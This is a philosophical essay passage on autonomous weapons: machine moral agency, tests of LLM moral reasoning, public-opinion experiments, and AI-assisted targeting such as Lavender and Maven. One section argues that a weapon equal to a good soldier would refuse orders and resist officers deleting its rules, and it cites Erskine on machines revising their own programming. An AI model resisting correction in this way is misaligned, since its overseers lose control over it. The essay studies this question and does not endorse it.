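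One requirement is the capacity to act intentionally, which takes beliefs, desires and intentions. Many of these don't feel like anything. A traveller may believe that Switzerland is a country, and pack her passport for that reason, without feeling the belief. Another requirement is the possession of moral concepts. Pain is the hardest case, but people use a third-person concept of pain whenever they think about somebody else's. A robot with that concept could know that people in pain want the pain to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain changes what people do. Semler thinks this is enough for the robot to know its obligations.

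She also requires responsiveness to moral reasons. If a man's quickest way home would involve injuring a bystander, he must notice the injury, count it against that route, and be able to choose differently because of it. Her last requirement is moral understanding, which she describes as the ability to follow and give explanations of why an act is wrong and to apply them to similar cases. She adds, against Purves and colleagues, that if nobody can reduce morality to rules, this is a problem for a certain way of programming machines and is unrelated to whether they are conscious. She then imagines a robot of this kind that has harmed someone. It can explain why the act was wrong and offer compensation, but it has no idea what being hurt is like. She doesn't see why that should stop people from holding it responsible.

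The philosopher Carissa Véliz calls algorithms "moral zombies". In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary being that behaves exactly like a person but has no experiences. As Semler presents Véliz's view, an agent must "feel the pull" of moral reasons and care about what it does to others. It must have some sense of what pleasure and pain are, though it need not have felt every sort of pain.

Semler replies that a little experience gives people little understanding. Having been sad doesn't enable someone to understand depression, and a person who has never been a refugee can still see why it matters morally that someone is one. Nobody knows what it is like for an octopus to suffer, but people understand that making one suffer is wrong.

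But Semler admits that everyone in these examples is conscious. People probably care whether octopuses feel pain because they know what pain is like, even if they don't know what it is like for an octopus. A robot without experiences would know that pain is bad in roughly the way a man with no sense of humour knows that a joke is funny. He might predict exactly when everyone will laugh without understanding what is funny about it.

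But the humourless man can still have a duty not to ruin other people's jokes, even though he doesn't understand them, since he knows that people mind and he is able to keep quiet. So Semler may be right about duties even if Véliz is right about understanding. Semler also accepts that some decisions might be reserved for conscious agents even if machines could be moral agents, as long as someone gives an argument for this. The decision to kill is a plausible candidate, but the objection to a machine making it would then be that the machine isn't conscious, whether or not it has duties.

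Even a machine that satisfied Semler would not satisfy Skerker and colleagues, who also require a duty-bearer to have morally significant interests of her own. Their example is a landlord who respects another landlord's building because she expects him to respect hers. A robot with nothing to lose couldn't take part in such an exchange. But people often prefer to give power over their affairs to someone with no stake in them, such as an executor who inherits nothing under the will. The executor has other interests, but they aren't what makes her trustworthy.

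### A robot that responds to blame

The philosopher Zac Cogley, who proposed machine guilt in an article for The Gradient, thinks a robot could be morally responsible without being able to suffer. He argues that any robot that works among people must learn from its moral mistakes, and that people mostly point out these mistakes by blaming each other, so engineers have good reason to build robots that respond to blame. They might train a neural network on recordings and simulations of battles in which people have scored each possible action as more or less right.

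Suppose such a robot shoots someone it shouldn't have. Cogley holds that it deserves blame if it can register that the act was wrong and how serious it was, admit this to the people who blame it, and change what it will do next time. We blame wrongdoers to mark their acts as wrong and to get them to acknowledge it, and blaming this robot would achieve both. He concludes that we could also have reason to do something like punish it. The robot would improve without the pain of guilt that human offenders may need.

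A spam filter also changes when a user tells it that it has made a mistake, and nobody thinks it deserves a reprimand. Cogley's robot does more than the filter, because it represents some acts as wrong and not merely as errors, but it is hard to say whether that is enough for it to deserve one. People's reactions to robots won't settle the question. In an experiment Cogley describes, participants had to find seven objects in a room, and a robot called Robovie wrongly insisted that they had found only five. Sixty-five per cent held Robovie accountable to some degree, while nobody said the same of a vending machine. But the experimenters were secretly operating Robovie, so it had not made any decisions itself.

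A bigger problem is that Cogley's robot would have moral abilities only within its own line of work. He expects a military robot to learn the difference between fighters and civilians but not, say, between students and professors. But a soldier has to know what a funeral is to hold her fire at the cemetery for the right reason, and what a letter from home is to spare a sentry who is reading one. There may be no short list of concepts that covers the reasons for sparing someone. Language models at least don't have this limitation, because they learn from an enormous range of human writing.

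### Morals and manners

According to Skerker and colleagues, any mentally normal adult can tell that moral rules differ in kind from the rules of games, sailing or matching shirts and ties, but an autonomous weapon can't. Psychologists study this ability by asking people about acts such as punching a boy in the face or wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. Most people think the punch would be wrong whatever the authorities said, but that the T-shirt is wrong only because of custom. Semler agrees that having moral concepts plausibly requires at least this ability, so defenders of artificial moral agents can't simply dismiss the claim.

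Arkin's governor would fail the test. It stores the laws of war in a long-term memory that people can change only with two-key permission. Its rule against bombing hospitals, like the rule about T-shirts, therefore applies only until someone with enough authority changes it.

Language models are much harder to catch out. In *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) asked 68 students on an introductory philosophy course to explain why each of ten acts was or wasn't wrong. Five were moral offences, such as robbing someone at gunpoint, and five were breaches of convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. The researchers picked the best student answer for each act and paired it with the first answer from GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. A representative sample of American adults, 286 after exclusions, compared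 the ten pairs without knowing that a computer had written half of the answers.

The participants tended to prefer GPT-4's answers and rated their author as more intelligent, fair, trustworthy and virtuous, but saw no clear difference in compassion. The preference was reliable but modest, with a median of 1.4 on a scale where 0 meant no preference and 10 meant choosing GPT-4 every time. Once Aharoni and colleagues revealed that a computer had written one answer in each pair, 80 per cent of participants identified that answer more than half the time, and many mentioned its word choice and length. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes GPT-4's apparent superiority to its style.

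The experiment measured what people thought of the answers. The researchers had sorted the acts into moral and conventional ones themselves, and a well-written answer about the T-shirt could still confuse custom with morality. So the ratings show that GPT-4 could sound like a good judge of right and wrong, but not that it could tell moral wrongs from breaches of convention.

GPT-4 is also several generations old. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026), leading models wrote rubrics listing the points a good analysis of a moral case should cover. Their rubrics captured 83 to 89 per cent of the considerations in rubrics written by humans. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) tested whether eight models could pick out what mattered morally in 1,000 invented situations from many areas of social life. Its verdict is optimistic, though changes to the descriptions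 significantly affected how many features the models listed.

Other work from the same year is less encouraging. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) reports that models apply moral values and social norms inconsistently, although it relies largely on studies from 2024 and 2025, whose models are now out of date. *Position* (2026) argues that researchers evaluating moral reasoning in AI have concentrated on whether models' answers match human values, and have paid less attention to whether models can find the right moral norm for a situation and apply it correctly. The second ability is much closer to what a weapon would need.

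Part of the disagreement comes from a distinction that Haas and colleagues drew in 2026 between giving morally acceptable answers (moral performance) and being able to give them for the right reasons (moral competence). According to *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026), they worry that a model may be a facsimile, which imitates moral reasoning without having stable commitments. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that a model can answer from several incompatible moral standpoints. A soldier who kept switching between such standpoints would worry her comrades, however good her arguments were. The same paper says that current models lack moral competence if competence requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others.

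The 2020 assumption is out of date if it is a claim about what machines can say. A current chatbot can easily explain that a family could make it acceptable to wear a T-shirt to their father's funeral but not to rob the other mourners. Skerker and colleagues can reply that appreciating a moral rule means treating it as a reason to act, not just classifying it correctly. They may be right, but this replaces an easily tested claim with one about what goes on inside the machine, which is much harder to test.

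### How many tests would be enough?

Philosophers can stipulate that a machine does whatever a good soldier would do, but an army would have to find out whether it does. *The Moral Turing Test* (2024) argues that a behavioural test can be enough to show that an AI acts morally. Even if that is true, a test can include only a limited number of questions.

Suppose a weapon gets all 1,000 test cases right, and the testers chose the cases at random from those it would meet in war. A weapon that was wrong 0.3 per cent of the time would still have about a one in twenty chance of a perfect score. So by the usual statistical standard, the testers can't rule out some 30 wrongful attacks in every 10,000. To rule out an error rate above one in a million, they would need about three million cases without a mistake, and somebody would have to know the right answer to each of them.

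War won't provide a random sample either, because the enemy will look for situations that the testers forgot. Even small changes may matter a lot. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) reports that models' scores on a standard questionnaire about moral development fall substantially when researchers change the language or the wording. This suggests that the models had been matching the form of the questions instead of reasoning from principles, since a principle against shooting prisoners, for example, should apply in any language.

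A lieutenant's instructors watch her handle a few dozen exercises, not three million, and then trust her with real decisions. They assume that she got the exercises right because she understood them, and that her understanding will carry over to cases nobody has thought of. The same few dozen answers from a machine are weaker evidence, because there are more ways it could have produced them. So even people who care only about conduct have a reason to care about moral competence. That reason concerns evidence rather than respect, so it would disappear if engineers somehow knew that the machine would never go wrong. The objection from the martial contract would remain.

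### If the machine qualified

A machine that behaves like a good soldier in every situation must also behave like one towards its own side. If a commander announces that hospitals are now fair targets, a good soldier will refuse to bomb them. A machine equivalent to her would also refuse, and it would have to resist if two officers tried to use their keys to delete its rule against bombing hospitals, so few armies would want to buy it.

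Erskine (2024), in *AI and the future of IR*, makes something like this a condition of moral agency. She argues that a machine could bear duties only if it had what she calls reflexive autonomy, the ability to evaluate and revise its own programming and act for its own reasons. Such a machine could also choose to break moral rules, so she thinks it borders on incoherent to want a weapon that is both completely autonomous and certain to obey the ethics of war. This may go slightly too far, since some people can be relied on never to murder anyone and are no less free for it. But we can rely on them because of their character, which their superiors can't simply install.

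A machine like that might have claims of its own. In *Does Terminator Have Rights?*, Robillard (2025) repeats his view that a weapon responsible for its own decisions would have rights, or at least interests, but he doesn't expect anyone to build one. He thinks no program will ever be conscious, and that appealing to complexity and emergence explains consciousness no better than appealing to magic.

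Others doubt that rights come with responsibility. Erskine points out that we hold states responsible for what they do without thinking that a state has a moral right to exist for its own sake, and she expects that artificial moral agents would be similar. Semler also allows that such agents might have responsibility without rights, in case only conscious beings have rights. Cogley would have engineers leave out the capacity for pain, though he thinks they would have a duty to try to find out whether they had succeeded. Instinct won't help them much in finding out. Erskine recounts the trial of a mine-clearing robot, built like a stick insect, that lost a leg with each mine it set off and kept crawling forward on the others. When it was down to its last leg, the colonel in charge stopped the trial because he found it inhumane.

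If Erskine and Semler are right, an army could perhaps have a weapon that had duties but no rights. Skerker and colleagues can't accept this as their account stands, because they say that a duty-bearer must have morally significant interests. If they dropped that condition, a machine without such interests might qualify, and the sentry could cede his right to it after all.

If they keep the condition, any machine that qualified would have something to lose, and deleting its rule about hospitals would be more like brainwashing than maintenance. The martial contract also covers only soldiers who freely enlisted, and a machine built as a weapon did not enlist. An officer who sent it into battle might well wrong the machine, though she would no longer wrong the sentry.

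## The drone strike experiments: how people judge a human and a machine

Skerker and colleagues offer the martial contract partly to explain why many people find killing by machine grotesque, though one of the three doesn't. If those who do are mostly worried that the machine will hit the wrong house, the contract has much less to explain. Sparrow's argument depends even more on why people object, since he holds that sending a robot is disrespectful partly because people see it that way.

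### The missile and the child

*AI in the Sky* (Malle, Magar and Scheutz, 2019) reports three survey studies about a planned missile strike on a terrorist compound. Launching the strike would put a child's life at risk, while cancelling it would protect the child but risk a terrorist attack. The researchers varied only whether a human drone pilot, an autonomous drone or an artificial intelligence made the decision, so they could compare how people judged the same decision by each.

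Seventy-two per cent of participants were comfortable making moral judgements about the AI, but only 51 per cent about the autonomous drone. Those who were comfortable applied the same norms to the machines as to the pilot. But they blamed humans and machines differently, and the difference depended on whether the strike went ahead. Malle and colleagues think this is because people less readily see a machine as part of a social structure, which can justify what its members do. For instance, commanders' approval may count in a pilot's favour.

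In *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?*, a review of research of this kind, Malle and Scheutz (2021) again report that many people hold artificial agents to human norms. But the finding leaves out the 49 per cent who weren't comfortable judging the drone, and they may include those who agree with Skerker and colleagues that it isn't a moral agent. Someone who won't blame a drone for killing a child can still blame the officer who sent it. The finding may therefore be weaker evidence than it seems against the idea that people think machines shouldn't make such decisions.

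### What the polls pick up

In Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries*, 61 per cent of 18,795 people opposed using lethal autonomous weapons in war and 22 per cent supported it, though in India 50 per cent supported it and 37 per cent opposed it. In a 2020 Ipsos survey cited in Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka's *Algorithmic Aversion?*, about 66 per cent of opponents said that letting machines make lethal decisions would cross a moral line, and about 53 per cent said that the weapons would be unaccountable.

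It is hard to know what people mean when they say that an autonomous weapon crosses a moral line. Someone who expects it to kill children by mistake might well say so. Rosendorf and colleagues add that polls which give no context may pick up a general dislike of war. One way around this is to have people compare weapons. The political scientist Michael Horowitz did this in an experiment that started from an earlier American poll, as he explains in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016). Opposition weakened substantially when the autonomous weapon was more militarily useful than the alternatives.

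The wording of survey questions matters too. In January 2026, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch asked 9,000 people in nine countries how appropriate they found six military uses of AI (*Beyond Killer Robots*, 2026). A defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention was rated lowest in every country, but its average rating fell below the midpoint only in Britain, at 3.89 on a scale from 1 to 7. This looks much more permissive than the Ipsos result, perhaps because the question described a defensive system and mentioned "enemy units" rather than people. The researchers expect that an offensive weapon would have met more principled opposition.

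Jungherr and colleagues also measured that opposition directly, for example by asking whether machines should ever make life-and-death decisions without human control. People who objected in principle were less likely to approve of the autonomous defence system, but their objection hardly affected their overall attitude to the six uses. Even for the autonomous system, believing that AI benefits society predicted people's answers about four times as strongly as principled opposition did.

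Opinion also shifts with what rivals do. American support for developing AI-enabled weapons rose to 53 per cent in a Gallup survey when respondents imagined another country working on them, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025). This shift doesn't show that they had no moral objection to begin with. A rival's research programme can't change whether a machine wrongs the sentry it shoots, but it might give people a reason to wrong him anyway.

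### When the machine makes fewer mistakes

*Algorithmic Aversion?* reports the most useful experiment for the dispute over respect. In June 2022, Rosendorf and colleagues asked 999 American adults to imagine a UN-backed operation against the Islamist group Boko Haram in Nigeria. A commander wants to attack a suspected training camp in a village and can send either a drone whose human pilot picks the target or one whose computer does. Both drones keep the attackers equally far from danger, so distance can't explain a preference for one over the other, as it might if the choice were between a robot and an infantryman.

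When the description didn't mention the risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents, only 7 per cent of participants chose the autonomous drone. When participants learned that the risk was the same for both drones, the odds of choosing it roughly doubled, which implies that about 13 per cent did. When the piloted drone was modestly more likely to hit civilians, the odds were about ten times higher than when the risks were equal, which implies that about 60 per cent chose the autonomous one. Making the piloted drone much more dangerous than the autonomous one didn't significantly increase the odds further.

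Part of the original aversion evidently came from a belief that autonomous drones were less accurate. In a separate survey of 300 Americans, people who read the version without risk figures guessed that the autonomous drone had a 55 per cent chance of misidentifying its target, against 37 per cent for the piloted one. But those who thought the risks were about equal still tended to choose the pilot. Some gave reasons similar to those of Skerker and colleagues. One wrote that killing "needs to be done by human hands", and another that "Humans have compassion, computers don't."

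The preference for the pilot that remains when the risks are equal may not be strong. Participants had to choose one drone or the other, so someone who finds the machine slightly worse would make the same choice as someone who finds it abhorrent. More people chose the machine when it was a little safer, which suggests that for many people the preference is a tie-breaker. Skerker and colleagues can accept this, since their objection is only *pro tanto*. But if a modest reduction in risk is enough to outweigh the objection, then either the objection is weak or people give each civilian life great weight against it.

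About a third of participants apparently kept the pilot even when the machine was much safer. They may think that no number of lives saved could justify sending the machine, or they may not have believed the figures. An experiment registered by Chan and Kurtis (2026), in *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence*, could help to distinguish these two groups. They planned to ask about 1,500 Americans to choose between human decision-makers and an AI system, first with no stated difference in results. They would then improve the AI's results step by step, by as much as 100 per cent, to find people who never switch. Half of the participants would consider weapons and the other half AI judges.

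Chan and Kurtis also wanted to test whether people would give up money for their principles. Participants in the weapons group would be able to double, cancel or leave alone a $100 donation to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, and one of their choices would be carried out. They would earn a 75-cent bonus only if they left the donation alone. That is a small sum, but in most surveys participants give up nothing for their answers. The registration, from May 2026, contains the plan but no results.

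### Dignity and responsibility

The public seems less troubled by the responsibility gap than philosophers are. Rosendorf and colleagues tried to separate worries about accuracy from worries about responsibility and dignity. They told one group that the risks were equal and that officers would answer for any unlawful civilian deaths. This group was no more willing to choose the autonomous drone than a group told only that the risks were equal. In another survey, of 1,037 people, 57 per cent thought it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for civilian deaths caused by the autonomous drone, but they were no more likely than the others to reject it.

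In the same survey, 71 per cent saw no difference between the two drones in terms of human dignity, yet 41 per cent thought it less ethical to be killed by the computer program than by the pilot. These results are awkward for people who base their objection on dignity, but they are compatible with the objection of Skerker and colleagues, which is about permission and doesn't appeal to dignity. In a smaller analysis of about 160 respondents, how ethical people found the killing still predicted their choice of drone after the researchers controlled for expected mistakes and military effectiveness. This is some of the best evidence that the aversion isn't only about results.

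A month after the main experiment, the researchers questioned 836 of the original participants again and found that those more concerned about dignity had been less likely to choose the machine. However, one of the three questions used to measure this concern was whether "only humans should be allowed to kill other humans", and people who agreed with that would very likely have preferred the human pilot anyway. When the machine was even modestly safer, many people with such concerns appeared willing to set them aside.

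Horowitz and Maxey (2026), in *Morally opposed?*, likewise found in two American surveys that moral conviction about autonomous weapons was common but that opponents had different reasons. Some objected to features the weapons would have no matter how well they worked, while others' moral views depended on outcomes, especially on whether civilians would be protected. So people can have strong moral feelings about these weapons that aren't about who makes the decision.

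### Is the feeling about the contract?

If the martial contract explains the aversion, people should mind more when the machine attacks soldiers than when it attacks terrorists. Terrorists, unlike soldiers, aren't parties to the contract, so they can't complain that the other side broke its terms. Most experiments can't test this because, like the one about Boko Haram, they use only one kind of enemy.

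A newer experiment, which Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka ran with Anja Dahlmann in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China, did vary the enemy. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, support did not differ significantly between a terrorist group and an aggressive state as the opponent. Information about the risk of hitting the wrong target had similar effects in all four countries, although overall support was higher in China. The similar support for both opponents counts against the explanation from the contract, but not decisively. Participants may have been thinking mainly about bystanders, who are the same whoever the enemy is, and some may have felt that soldiers of an aggressive state had forfeited their place in any contract.

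People can also object to a weapon when a duty-bearer is using it. Peace Research Center Prague's *What makes a weapon too horrific to use?* describes an experiment in which Americans compared strikes that differed in casualties, chances of success and type of weapon. Even when the casualties and effectiveness were the same, they liked chemical weapons less than cluster munitions, and nuclear weapons least of all. A person decides to use a nuclear weapon, so the objection can't be that no person made the decision. The aversion to autonomous weapons that remains when the risks are equal might also be a reaction to a kind of weapon that sounds horrible.

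Research by the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray comes closer to the idea of a duty-bearer. *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* reports nine studies in which people disliked machines making such decisions in driving, law, medicine and war, even when the decisions turned out well. The belief that machines can neither fully think nor feel statistically mediated this aversion. One remedy the researchers tried was making a machine seem more capable of feeling. These findings fit Skerker and colleagues' account of a duty-bearer and Haiden's appeal to consciousness equally well.

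These explanations would be hard to separate using ordinary machines, because people think machines lack nearly all the relevant traits. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), 975 participants rated the minds of 26 entities. They rated AIs between inanimate objects and ants on abilities such as planning and acting, and thought ChatGPT was about as capable of pleasure and pain as a rock. When people with these views prefer a pilot to a drone, they could want a human, a conscious being or a duty-bearer.

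### From disliking a weapon to being wronged by it

Even a very good experiment would show only what people object to. Whether Perna's surgeons wronged him depended on what he had agreed to, so a survey of strangers' feelings about substitute surgeons could not have settled it.

The evidence matters more for Sparrow's argument, because a convention exists only if enough people share it. The finding that 71 per cent of respondents saw no difference in dignity fits poorly with a shared understanding that sending an autonomous drone, rather than a piloted one, shows contempt. It doesn't rule out such an understanding, since some respondents may have thought both drones equally degrading, or that terrorists had no dignity to offend.

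The experiments also bear on what civilians could reasonably accept. Like the caretaker at the fuel depot, most participants preferred the machine once it was safer for civilians. But they were Americans choosing a weapon for use in a Nigerian village, and the experiments included no villagers.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

None of these experiments separates being a duty-bearer from being human or being conscious. Skerker and colleagues need that separation, because they say that soldiers cede their rights "not to humans per se" but to agents who can reason morally. A better experiment would keep the target, the weapon's accuracy and the number of deaths the same, and vary only who or what picks the target. It would have to include some unlikely attackers:

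| Who or what picks the target | If people want a human | If people want a conscious attacker | If people want a duty-bearer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A conscientious soldier | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| A sociopath who keeps the rules | Accept | Accept | Object |
| A morally mature alien officer | Object | Accept | Accept |
| A perfectly trained dog | Object | Accept | Object |
| An autonomous weapon | Object | Object | Object |

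Studies that compare only a soldier with an autonomous weapon can't distinguish the three explanations, since all three predict the same answers. The sociopath and alien cases are the most useful for distinguishing them. Participants may not believe that the sociopath will behave, or that the dog can recognise a white flag, so the researchers should ask everyone how many mistakes they expect each attacker to make and take this into account. Besides asking which attacker people prefer, they should ask whether the dead soldier would have had a complaint against the officer who sent the attacker, since that is the matter in dispute.

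Soldiers would be the best participants, because Skerker and colleagues suspect that the aversion comes from how service personnel understand their profession. *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* reports a study of cadets acting as drone operators, but that study tested whether an AI's behavior affects the cadets' own decisions.

In a further version, researchers could tell half of the soldiers that both armies had agreed in advance to accept attacks by autonomous weapons. If those soldiers stopped objecting, that would suggest they do care about permission, but think they can give it to the officer who sends the machine.

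## The analyst who approves a machine's target list

Software can propose a target, which an officer approves before an aircraft or missile crew carries out the strike. The officer may have so little time and information that it is hard to say she chose anyone. Yet the software isn't an autonomous weapon, because a human decides before anyone fires, so on the face of it Skerker and colleagues should have no objection.

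### Lavender

The best-known example comes from Gaza. In *Lavender*, Abraham (2024) reported for +972 Magazine that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants and potential bombing targets. According to The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza*, his account relies on six unnamed sources in Israeli intelligence, and a parallel report in the Guardian used the same sources. Fortune (2024) adds that the army had previously allowed assassinations only after a thorough assessment found that the target was a senior Hamas operative.

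According to the passage that Longreads' *Lavender* (2024) reprints, officers early in the war didn't have to check why the machine had picked someone or look at the raw intelligence. One source called the human role a "rubber stamp" and said officers normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male. At that pace, one officer could get through 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or just over five working weeks. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) repeats the magazine's finding that Lavender was wrong about 10 per cent of the time, for example because a man had the same name as a Hamas member or had inherited someone's phone number.

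Abraham's sources also said that in the first weeks of the war, the army allowed officers to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior operative whom Lavender had marked. They said the army several times approved killing more than 100 civilians for a single senior commander.

The Israeli military rejects much of this. It told the Guardian that it doesn't use AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one, and that the "system" is only a database for cross-checking intelligence. It also said that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definitions. The army and the sources agree that the database exists but disagree about what officers did with it. Both could be partly right, since an army may require independent checks and its officers may still spend only 20 seconds on them. The 20-second figure is one person's description, and no outsider has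 been able to measure how long the checks took.

### Maven and the school in Minab

The American counterpart, the Maven Smart System made by the data company Palantir, combines satellite, drone, radar and other intelligence to identify potential targets. Hudson (2026), in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, cites a Reuters report that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran. Newsweek (November 2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the pace at more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That is about one every 86 seconds, but many people were working at once, so the figure doesn't show how long anyone spent on each target.

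On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Bloomberg later reported that flawed intelligence, out-of-date satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI had all contributed, citing officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. Erfan (2026) summarises that review in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, a headline that overstates AI's role. A French summary, *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*, adds that some Pentagon staff reportedly knew within hours that the United States was responsible. President Trump had publicly blamed Iran.

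The strike and the rough number of deaths are well established, but how much the software contributed is not, because the evidence comes from officials describing a document that the Pentagon hasn't published. The Pentagon opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a CNN report that the military put off a related intelligence review. Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that members of Congress called for the findings in July. Newsweek reports that the Pentagon still hadn't released them by 26 November.

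Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, September 2026). By November the company was emphasising civilian protection, which *Palantir's New Pitch* (TIME, 2026) presents as preparation for a divided Washington. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time of the strike. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he didn't know what role Claude had played, if any, and that a human makes the final decision, according to *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (The Next Web, June 2026).

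If he is right, then a human approved the attack on the school. That person could presumably appreciate the value of a child's life and would have been horrified to learn who was in the building. This did not protect the children, because the person did not know they were there. According to Erfan, the army relied on the software for work that used to take human analysts hours, and in those hours someone might have noticed that the building was a school. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, reports a Ukrainian drone developer's view that Minab exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. All this is a strong reason to make people check targets carefully. Because the case involves a terrible mistake, it is a much weaker reason to think that a duty-bearer must choose the target even when a machine would choose equally well.

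### Is a 20-second approval enough?

The martial contract doesn't obviously cover members of Hamas, since terrorists aren't parties to it. So suppose an army uses the reported procedure against the soldiers of an ordinary, fairly decent state. A name comes up on a captain's screen, she checks that it belongs to a man, and she approves the strike. She does this a few hundred times a day and hardly ever refuses.

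The captain meets all ten of Skerker and colleagues' conditions for being a duty-bearer, even though she is thinking about lunch, because they require only the capacity for moral judgement. The soldiers on her list have apparently ceded their right to her, and she acts on that permission. If a duty-bearer must also be reluctant and weigh the decision, her approvals probably fall short, but so do many experienced soldiers' decisions.

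On Skerker and colleagues' account, the officer who sent the machine into the wood wronged the sentry it shot. Suppose a radio link now shows the captain each sentry for 20 seconds before the machine fires, and she always presses "yes". The same man dies at almost the same moment, but the first answer implies that nobody has wronged him. It is hard to believe that her button press is what the officer owed him.

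In the coded room, it seemed that a duty-bearer's conscience must at least be able to affect the decision. Skerker and colleagues could go further and require that she have a real opportunity to use her judgement, whether or not she takes it. She would need enough time, some relevant information, and the power to refuse. This fits their view better than requiring her to agonise. The bored gunner had the opportunity and wasted it, whereas the captain can't find out whether a man is a soldier or has merely inherited a soldier's phone. She is only a little better placed than the lieutenant in the coded room, since she can at least save the women.

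The requirement would also explain why a gun crew may fire at a map reference without knowing who is there, since someone else had the opportunity to consider the target. But others in the captain's army had that opportunity too. Senior officers tested and approved the software, and commanders decided what sort of man it should look for. They were deciding about a whole class of people, as an officer does when she sends a machine into a wood. If such decisions are enough to make the captain's strikes permissible, they seem to be enough for the machine's. If they aren't, a soldier on the captain's list has the same complaint as the sentry, even though a human was kept in the process.

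If the analyst's approval never changes the list, whether that matters depends on why. A pharmacist who checks a very careful doctor's prescriptions might go a year without rejecting one, but her check is still real because she would have caught a tenfold overdose. A pharmacist who stamps whatever arrives would have the same record. An army can test which of the two its analyst resembles. Airports test their luggage screeners by projecting images of weapons onto the scans, and an army could likewise slip 100 false names into a list of 1,000. If she rejects only the six that belong to women, she approved the other 94 without a real check.

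The analyst may still have to answer for her approval. A governor who signs death warrants without reading them has done something seriously wrong, and people can blame him partly because he signed. But his signature does nothing for the condemned man. A person can therefore be morally responsible for an approval that lacks the consideration that was supposed to show respect.

Software may also remove the reluctance of a person who still approves the targets. One Israeli intelligence officer told the Guardian that the machine "made it easier" to carry out large numbers of strikes because it "did it coldly". If respect requires only that this person be capable of reluctance, nothing was lost, since the officer was as capable of it as before. Anyone who values the reluctance itself should find the remark alarming and worry as much about how armies use software as about whether they keep a human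 in charge.

The reported ceilings on civilian deaths raise a separate problem. Suppose the captain reads that bombing a junior fighter's home will kill 14 of his relatives and neighbours. She approves because the ceiling is 15. No one has asked whether killing this man is worth 14 lives, as proportionality requires. The ceiling works like the table in Ronald Arkin's ethical governor, except that people apply it. If these deaths aren't proportionate, the captain wrongs the neighbours, even though she is the kind of being to whom they could have ceded a right.

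### Heller and his critics

The captain would not surprise Kevin Jon Heller, who complained in 2023 that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an idealised soldier. Marta Bo replied in 2024 with *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative*, and Elke Schwarz and Neil Renic replied the same year with *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*. Heller's 2025 response, *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, quotes both papers at length.

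Schwarz and Renic accuse him of treating soldiers as "not merely flawed, but irredeemably so", while trusting companies' promises about the technology they sell. They also think it matters that machines can't understand vulnerability or the value of a life. Bo doubts that anyone can fairly compare human and machine errors, because there are no good statistics on human targeting errors. Her more important objection is that armies mostly combine soldiers with machines rather than replace them, so people should ask how the combination behaves. She gives Lavender as an example of software that may narrow its users' choices, and warns that its speed and scale make breaches of the law more likely.

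Heller replies that his argument is about consequences and that he would change his mind if the facts went against him. In his view, an army may use an autonomous weapon in a given situation only if it shows that the weapon would obey the law of war at least as well as human soldiers would. He thinks weapons could meet this standard fairly soon in the air and at sea, but perhaps never in close fighting in a city. Machines may learn from bad data, but soldiers have biases too, and trainers can't expose a recruit to a realistic fear of death. He adds that much of the law already has a "machine logic", because it relies on visible signs such as a uniform or raised hands. He accepts that some cases need human judgement, such as two boys playing with toy guns.

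He concedes more about people working with software. He says that Israel's reliance on Lavender creates "significant cause for concern", and that much research supports Bo's fear of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's advice too much. But he points out that this bias does harm only when the advice is wrong. When the advice is right, the danger is that people will ignore it. So he wants humans in the loop only if the weapons can't be trusted.

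This is too simple, because an army usually learns whether its software deserves trust by having people check what it produces, and an officer with 20 seconds can't check much. Heller's point about visible signs also works much better for distinction, where raised hands can show that a man has surrendered, than for proportionality, where nothing visible shows that 14 deaths are too many.

He is right, though, that whether such software saves civilians is a question of fact. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that the early use of military AI in Somalia reduced harm to civilians, and reports that harm increased. The increase may have other causes, since the Trump administration also loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017. But anyone who defends the software because it protects people now has to provide evidence that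 it does.

Most of Heller's case doesn't apply to the argument about permission. He repeatedly asks Schwarz and Renic why a human decision would make war less violent, but Skerker and colleagues never say that it would. He also thinks it ethically problematic to reject a weapon that would cause fewer civilian deaths. Their objection is only *pro tanto*, so it doesn't require anyone to reject such a weapon.

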